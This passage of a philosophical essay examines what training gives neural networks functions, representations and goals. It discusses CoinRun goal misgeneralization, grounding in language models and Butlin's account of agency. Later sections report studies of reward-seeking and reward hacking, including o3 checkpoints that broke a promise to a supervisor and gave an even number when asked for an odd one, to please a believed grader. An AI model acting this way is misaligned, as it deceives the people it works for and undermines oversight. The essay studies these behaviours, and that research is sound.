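A selected-effects theorist can apply Sober's distinction to the reward. The game gave points for touching the coin and would have given none for reaching a wall with no coin beside it, so training selected the habit of running right for its effect of getting the coin. But running right made a difference too, because it was how the agent reached the coin. As with the antelopes' haemoglobin, the habit persists because of a chain of effects, in which the agent ran right, reached the end, touched the coin and scored.

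The theorist may therefore say that the running was for getting coins and fails when someone moves the coin, just as a frog's snap fails when it hits a pellet instead of food. She may add that training also selected running right, as a means of getting coins.

She may not conclude from the test that the habit's function had been reaching the end all along, because what the agent did after training is not part of the history that gave the habit its function. She also may not infer from the function that the agent will look for coins or that some part of the network detects them. If no part responds to coins, then on Neander's theory no part has the function of detecting them.

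There is something odd about the claim that the running was for coins. Suppose the designers had given 10 points for reaching the end of the level instead. In every training level,

reward for touching the coin = reward for reaching the end,

and training changes the weights only according to the rewards, the agent's moves and what was on the screen. With the same random numbers, the agent would have received the same rewards at the same moments and finished with the same weights. We would then have two identical agents, produced by identical sequences of changes, and yet running right would be for getting coins in one and for reaching the end in the other. A historical theory can accept this, because the history includes why each reward arrived. But this difference in function makes no difference to anything the agents do.

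### Breaking the tie

A few exceptions in training can be enough to change the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets the coin by accident in 55.5% of those levels, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude program did. Ignoring the coin then costs it an average of only

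0.02 × 0.445 × 10 ≈ 0.09 points

per level, out of a possible 10. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another remedy that worked. When the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. In both cases the history now includes occasions on which going for the coin paid and running to the end didn't.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared the original levels with unrewarded ones in which the coin had moved, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The earlier rewards fitted both hypotheses, so a person chose between two pictures. An agent trained on the chosen hypothesis got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for one trained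 on the average of the two hypotheses, without the person's help.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for the informative levels during training. It uses regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent that runs right has no regret when the coin is at the end but a lot when the coin is somewhere else, so a program that searches for levels with high regret tends to find the ones that distinguish the two descriptions. The paper also checks that its low-scoring agents were competently pursuing the wrong thing and not just playing badly. In one game, for example, an agent needs one key per chest and can reach at most three chests in the relevant levels, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

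### The same history, different habits

Later experiments show that a network does not predictably learn the simpler of two descriptions that fit its history, although CoinRun might suggest that it does. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to have learned the colour and not the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and then found that changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, could turn a preference for colour into a preference for shape.

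Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. Twelve agents were trained on one target, and the other 96 were trained on a first target and then a second. They then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first. Each agent's preferences were orderly enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes.

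Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted through the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. An agent that had learned to seek crosses could still be drawn to them after 3 million steps of training in which only a diamond earned any reward. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, functions depend only on recent selection, so seeking crosses may no longer be a function of anything in that agent. It would then be a vestige that still affects where the agent goes.

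### What do the states of a language model represent?

A chatbot asked for the capital of Poland will answer "Warsaw". Training shaped a state inside the model that helps produce this answer. It could have selected that state for indicating which city is the capital, which word usually follows "the capital of Poland is", or which city people believe to be the capital. These are almost always the same, so philosophers who disagree about the state's function face a problem much like the one about the frog.

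Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. They accept that a model which learns from text has no direct contact with things like coconuts or uranium. Most people have no direct contact with uranium either, but they can think about it because they have heard or read what others say. A state needs some link of this kind, and training must also have selected it for carrying the information.

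Coelho Mollo and Millière's stronger argument concerns training on human preferences. If judges always prefer the more truthful of two answers, training favours whichever internal states help to produce truthful answers. Those states would then have the function of tracking facts, even in a model that still gets some facts wrong. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that such training adds little, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that training can add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a new standard of success.

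Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pre-training is sometimes enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found patterns of activity inside it that corresponded to whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they altered the pattern for one square, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training selected these patterns because keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict moves.

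This example has the frog's problem too, because the moves so far fully determine the position on an Othello board. A state that tracks the board therefore also summarises the text, and no legal game could separate the two descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about indeterminacy are misguided when theories of content serve as scientific explanations, but their critics largely dispute which description of the history is correct.

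### Statistics, beliefs and borrowed contact

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers the same theory of representation but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe.

Sober's distinction gives this view some support. Imagine a judge who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and so rewards the answer "Sydney" and marks down "Canberra". Changing only the judge's belief would change the reward, but changing only the fact would not. So the belief is what makes the difference at the last step before the reward.

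How much this matters depends on the judges' mistakes. Suppose they rate 1,000 answers and are wrong about the facts in 50. Training then favours the judges' beliefs over the truth in those 50 cases and never favours the truth over their beliefs. CoinRun shows that exceptions this rare can change what a network learns. But a network can learn the difference between the judges' beliefs and the truth only if the mistakes follow a pattern, as popular misconceptions do.

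Judges' beliefs are also only one link in a causal chain. Judges mostly believe that Warsaw is Poland's capital because it is, so the fact affects the belief, which affects the rating, which affects the weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière name the fact, while the ICML paper names the belief. Some training doesn't involve judges. When a program checks a model's code by running it, the reward depends on whether the code passes, not on what anyone believes about it.

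Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to the whole comparison with animals. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the frog itself suffers from the error. A language model that misstates a fact about fire doesn't get burned. People who know fire from experience rate its answer, and only the rating affects the model. Cojocariu grants that training selects states and that a causal chain leads from real fires to the model's weights. But on this view, the model's connection to the world derives from the raters' own.

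Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers soon use words differently, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself.

The example shows that a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its new surroundings, but that is a weak reason to deny that its states had a worldly function. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets would go on snapping, and nobody concludes that its snap was never for catching food. A thing also doesn't generally have to benefit from its own function, since a can opener gains nothing from opened cans. Cojocariu argues more convincingly that theories like Millikan's grew out of cases such as frogs and bees, in which the animal that represents is also the one that benefits.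 We can't assume that these theories apply when one thing represents and another benefits.

### Australia and Sydney

Iwan Williams proposes a way to test some of these claims in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Researchers have found that relations between a model's internal states often mirror relations in the world, such as the similarities between colours or the distances between cities. Because almost anything mirrors something, Williams argues that these states count as representations only if the model uses the relations between them in its processing and its success at its task depends on how well those relations match the thing represented.

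What counts as success depends in turn on how the model was trained. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next word. Williams thinks pre-training sets the next-word task, because a probable continuation lowers the loss whether or not it is true. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks training on human ratings can set the task of naming the capital.

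Even a model that only has to predict words might represent facts to do so. To continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capital and then adjust the answer. Williams therefore suggests experiments on cases where facts and word statistics differ. "Australia", for instance, may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more.

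The closest existing experiment is from 2023, by Chen, Gan and colleagues (not the Chen who studied BERT). When they pushed a model's internal states for cities away from the cities' true locations, the model became worse at identifying each city's country. Pushing towards the true locations helped only slightly. As Williams points out, they didn't try the same thing with word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although their models had only learned to predict text.

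### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of this dispute is about what happened in training. Developers could find out whether judges looked facts up or relied on memory, how often their ratings rewarded a popular mistake, and how much of the reward came from automatic checks. Williams's experiment could show whether a model uses a map of places or a table of word pairs. Repeating it on earlier checkpoints would help show whether the model already used the same one while the states were forming. If the ratings used to train a model had followed popular belief wherever it differed from the facts, Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from preference training would be much weaker for that model.

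Other parts of the dispute would remain even if we had a complete record of every rating and every change to the weights. We might learn from it that facts shaped beliefs and beliefs shaped ratings, but we would still have to decide which link in the chain to call the function. Millikan and Neander disagree in this way about the frog, although they agree about what frogs do. Cojocariu's objection is also mostly about theory, since Cojocariu accepts the causal chain and the selection but denies that they are enough.

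Developers can address this by designing a model's training history, whereas biologists can't change the history of the frog's ancestors. If developers want a model's states to track facts instead of people's beliefs, they can include questions that most people get wrong and reward only the correct answer, just as Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else in 2% of the levels.

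## When does a trained system have goals as well as functions?

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Training may likewise give a unit the function of detecting floppy ears without giving anything in the network a goal. Butlin asks what more a system needs to have one. On this view, functions and goals both set a standard by which an activity can succeed or fail. A glacier has neither, so nothing it does counts as a success or a failure. A heart can fail at its function, but only an agent can fail to achieve a goal, and Butlin treats having goals in this sense as the same thing as being an agent.

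### From pellets to pandas

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory, on which an action is behaviour governed by thought. Stated roughly, a system's output is an action if

- an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings,
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state, and
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets all three conditions. Dretske required learning in order to exclude things like thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Both have an internal state that tracks something and triggers a response, but the connection was set up by design in the thermostat and by evolution in the plant. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin accepts Dretske's point and suggests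 that agents should be somewhat independent of what their designers knew.

AlexNet, the image classifier, also meets the conditions, with its panda pattern as the internal state, but it only labels pictures and doesn't seem to pursue anything. If we called it a very simple agent, every trained spam filter would be one too, and "agent" would mean little more than "thing with learned functions".

### Learning from what happens next

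AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct answer for each input. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what it has just done. It may therefore have to do something that brings no reward to reach a situation where it can get a lot of reward.

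Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how the system's outputs change its later inputs influences the process, and that the process tends to increase reward over a whole episode.

Q-learning, a method that researchers used in 2015 to train a network to play Atari video games, shows how this can work. The program keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates the temporal-difference error,

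*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If the error is positive, the action has turned out better than expected, and the program raises its estimate.

Suppose a warehouse robot can either pick up a stray parcel, which earns 1 point, or open a door, which earns nothing, and then drive through to its charger, which earns 10 points. The episode ends when it picks up the parcel or reaches the charger. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the error. The table shows what happens if the robot tries the door three times.

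| Attempt | Error for opening the door | New estimate | Error for driving to the charger | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

Opening the door gets no credit at first, because the program hasn't yet recorded anything valuable behind it. By the end of the second attempt, the program's estimate for opening the door is higher than the parcel's 1 point, and with more attempts it approaches 9. The robot learns to open the door because this leads to the charger, although no reward directly followed the opening.

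Other methods assign credit differently. One builds a table of what follows each action and searches ahead through it. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action, without recording the situations in between. Butlin thinks both can produce agents, so a system can have a goal in this sense without representing it. Butlin also says the account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind or to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Dickinson's rat can therefore be acting in Butlin's sense even if it keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

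### A gambler, a frozen robot and a copy

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among slot machines with different average payouts. It learns from reward, but Butlin says such systems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Yet the system chooses a machine because that machine has paid well, which is as good a consequence etiology as the robot has for opening the door. Evidently, on Butlin's account, a system must learn to use means to an end, as well as learn from reward, to have a goal.

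Engineers often stop training a system once it is good enough and then use it with fixed weights. Butlin defines actions by how they came about, so the robot is still an agent after its weights are fixed, even though it can no longer learn. It still opens the door because doing so used to lead to the charger. On this view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

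The hardest case is a second network trained to copy the robot. Suppose engineers record what the trained robot does in every situation and use supervised learning to train the second network on the recordings. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, even though it behaves the same way. Its training compared each output with the recorded one, and would have worked just as well if doors never led to chargers. The value of opening doors explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, by explaining the recordings. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent.

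This is consistent, and it matches what we would say about a model that copies courtesy from other people's letters. But it doesn't help us predict what the copy will do. If the two networks respond identically to everything, the copy will find another route around a blocked aisle whenever the original does. If the original plans its routes, a sufficiently good copy may have to learn to plan too. If a system compares routes to a charger and picks the best, it is hard to deny that it has a goal.

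Butlin considers basing agency on reasoning in the moment instead of on history, but objects that this would not distinguish AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither reasons much before responding. This objection is a good reason to think that history matters for some goals, but not a good reason to think that a system without the right history can't have any.

### Language models that work on long tasks

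In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. In pre-training, a model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to exploit such effects. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it didn't learn under those conditions. Even looking several words ahead wouldn't be agency if the model did so only to predict the next word better. Butlin added that a chatbot able to predict users' replies could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate where a conversation might go and choose its words accordingly.

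Developers now also train leading models by reinforcement on long tasks. A model might read a bug report, search the code, edit a file, run the tests and edit the file again after an error, and receive a reward only if the tests finally pass. What it reads at each step depends on what it did earlier, and training can credit the early steps for the final reward. Butlin found these features missing from pre-training, so by Butlin's standard such models probably have goals, at least when they do this kind of work. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, also thinks that reinforcement learning can enable models to pursue goals effectively over longer periods.

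Not everything an agent does is an action. A model might be acting when it fixes software but only imitating when it writes a letter of condolence. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether chatbots have desires, because it isn't clear that chatbots' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of desires.

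### Shaped by reward, or aiming at it?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model doesn't necessarily want reward just because training selected its actions for their contribution to reward. His slogan was that reward is not the optimisation target. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a robot earns points because it notices litter and carries it to a bin. Training will strengthen its tendencies to notice litter and to head for the bin, even if the robot has no concept of points. Similarly, hawks have good eyes because good eyes led to more offspring, but they don't look around in order to have offspring.

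This argument shows that a system shaped by reward need not aim at reward, but such a system still might. The CoinRun agent could not form the idea of a grader, the process that scores outputs. A language model has learned about graders from its training text, and may even find the grading script among the files it is working on. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well in many tasks. If a model does this and scores well, training will strengthen the habit by the process Turner describes.

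More varied training could make reward-seeking more likely, according to a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. If 10,000 rounds of training are spread over 10 kinds of task, for example, a habit that works for only one kind gets about 1,000 rounds of practice. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets about 10, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could still benefit from all 10,000. But a comment on the post points out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Doing what the user asked is also a very general strategy, and reward-seeking outperforms it only when the grader rewards something else, so the quality of the grading probably matters as well as the variety of the tasks.

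Seeking reward is also different from reward hacking, which is developers' term for getting reward in an unintended way. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that scored points by spinning instead of racing, with no idea what a reward was. A model could also seek reward without hacking it, if it noticed that it could cheat on its tests but did the work honestly because it thought a grader would probably catch it.

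In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a more general way to think about such cases. They treat a model's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, including motives and habits, which gain or lose influence according to the consequences of the behaviour they produce. The motives that do well could include a desire for reward itself, a desire for something else, such as influence after release, to which reward is a means, or a collection of narrower drives that happen to score well together. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a similar picture, in which rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of others, and recommends asking whether a change in training affects what a model does or why it does it.

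All these motives could produce the same answers in training, so we can't tell from the record of rewards which one a model has. We need cases in which the motives lead to different behaviour, as with the frog's flies and small dark things.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Hempel and Oppenheim wanted a way to test whether someone had a motive without relying on the action it was supposed to explain. If a model acts out of a desire for reward and a belief about what earns it, changing the belief should change the action. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this idea. They describe the results in their paper and in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

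The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated a claim about what the grader wanted as true. They didn't just tell the model the claim because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't just imitate what it read.

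Each experiment used two copies of a model. One learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was

gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers had first tried changing the models' beliefs about one party at a time, but the models drew conclusions about the other parties too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and decided that the leadership must also want it. Putting two parties in conflict avoids this problem.

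Højmark and colleagues tested several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to everything in the documents.

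The researchers then tested the models' honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
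| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before training on any documents as after training on ones that said the grader rewarded finishing the job, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership now supposedly wanted the job finished.

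The researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they had some reason to know. They trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which was consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less deeply.

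These results are good evidence that beliefs about graders affected what the o3 checkpoints did, but weaker evidence about why. Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. A model might also treat the grader as the best guide to what counts as doing a coding task well, though that is a less natural explanation of breaking a promise. The researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader, and they limit their claims to the situations they tested.

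The effect may not be general. In a training course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. One student project is not strong evidence against the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more focused on its grader.

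### How a tendency spreads

A tendency to think about graders could also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to follow traits through training. In its simplest experiment, a program learned to choose among actions, and the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. The researchers gave some actions a trait that didn't affect the reward, and varied the trait's correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. The trait couldn't spread if no available action had it.

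Suppose half of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and these score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.4. If training reweights the answers in proportion to their rewards, the share that involve the grader changes by

Cov(reward, trait) / average reward = (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.1,

so it rises from 50% to 60%. The calculation is the same whether thinking about the grader raised the scores or just tended to accompany careful work. In Sober's terms, both cases involve selection *of* thinking about graders, but only the first involves selection *for* it.

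Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues including Shlegeris and Meinke, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait and not just its symptoms. The team confirmed that it works for several reinforcement-learning methods and models. One pressure worth measuring is the variety of training tasks, which favours reward-seeking in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. Researchers could train two models with the same amount of computing but different task variety, then measure the gap in the grader's favour for each.

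Desirable traits can also spread beyond the situations in which developers reward them. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' behaviour more broadly. But a model that wanted to please graders might also score well on tests of those traits, so it would be worth changing the trained models' beliefs about the grader to see whether they still behave well.

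### Goals of its own

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no autonomous goals, however well they perform. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and Heylighen thinks all value begins with the difference between what helps and what hinders this process. Animals have evolved internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects a possible poison before the poison can kill it. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself. It produces text for people, and its goals come from their prompts.

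This is a good reason not to assume that a model fears being switched off or competes for resources as an animal does, but a weaker reason to deny that models have any goals besides the user's. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4". A model that anticipates a grader's scores also has something like Heylighen's internal substitute, since it rejects low-scoring answers before the grader can. Heylighen could reply that the model still has nothing at stake, because a low score doesn't harm it as poison harms an animal. That seems right, but whether something can harm a system is a different question from whether the system has a goal.

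Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They criticise a proposal to measure how strongly a system is directed at a goal by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese in a maze scores highly. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and searching looks the same as wandering at random. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure reflects how well our model fits the system, not what goals the system has.

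Inspecting a network's weights may not reveal whether it has goals. In one experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, so such a program can fail to identify even a simple learned task from the weights. However, the small networks were classifiers trained on labelled examples, so on Butlin's account they had no goals.

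Their point about the cheese is harder to answer, and it applies to o3 as well. Højmark and colleagues' experiments separate doing what the grader rewards from doing what users or the leadership want. They don't separate pleasing the grader from pleasing whoever will check the work, which could include a person reading it later. The difference between the grader and the leadership is still not a matter of interpretation, because a model that sided with the leadership would have broken its promise in the opposite condition. To make the finer distinction, researchers can train two more copies with documents in which the grader and the later reader want different things.
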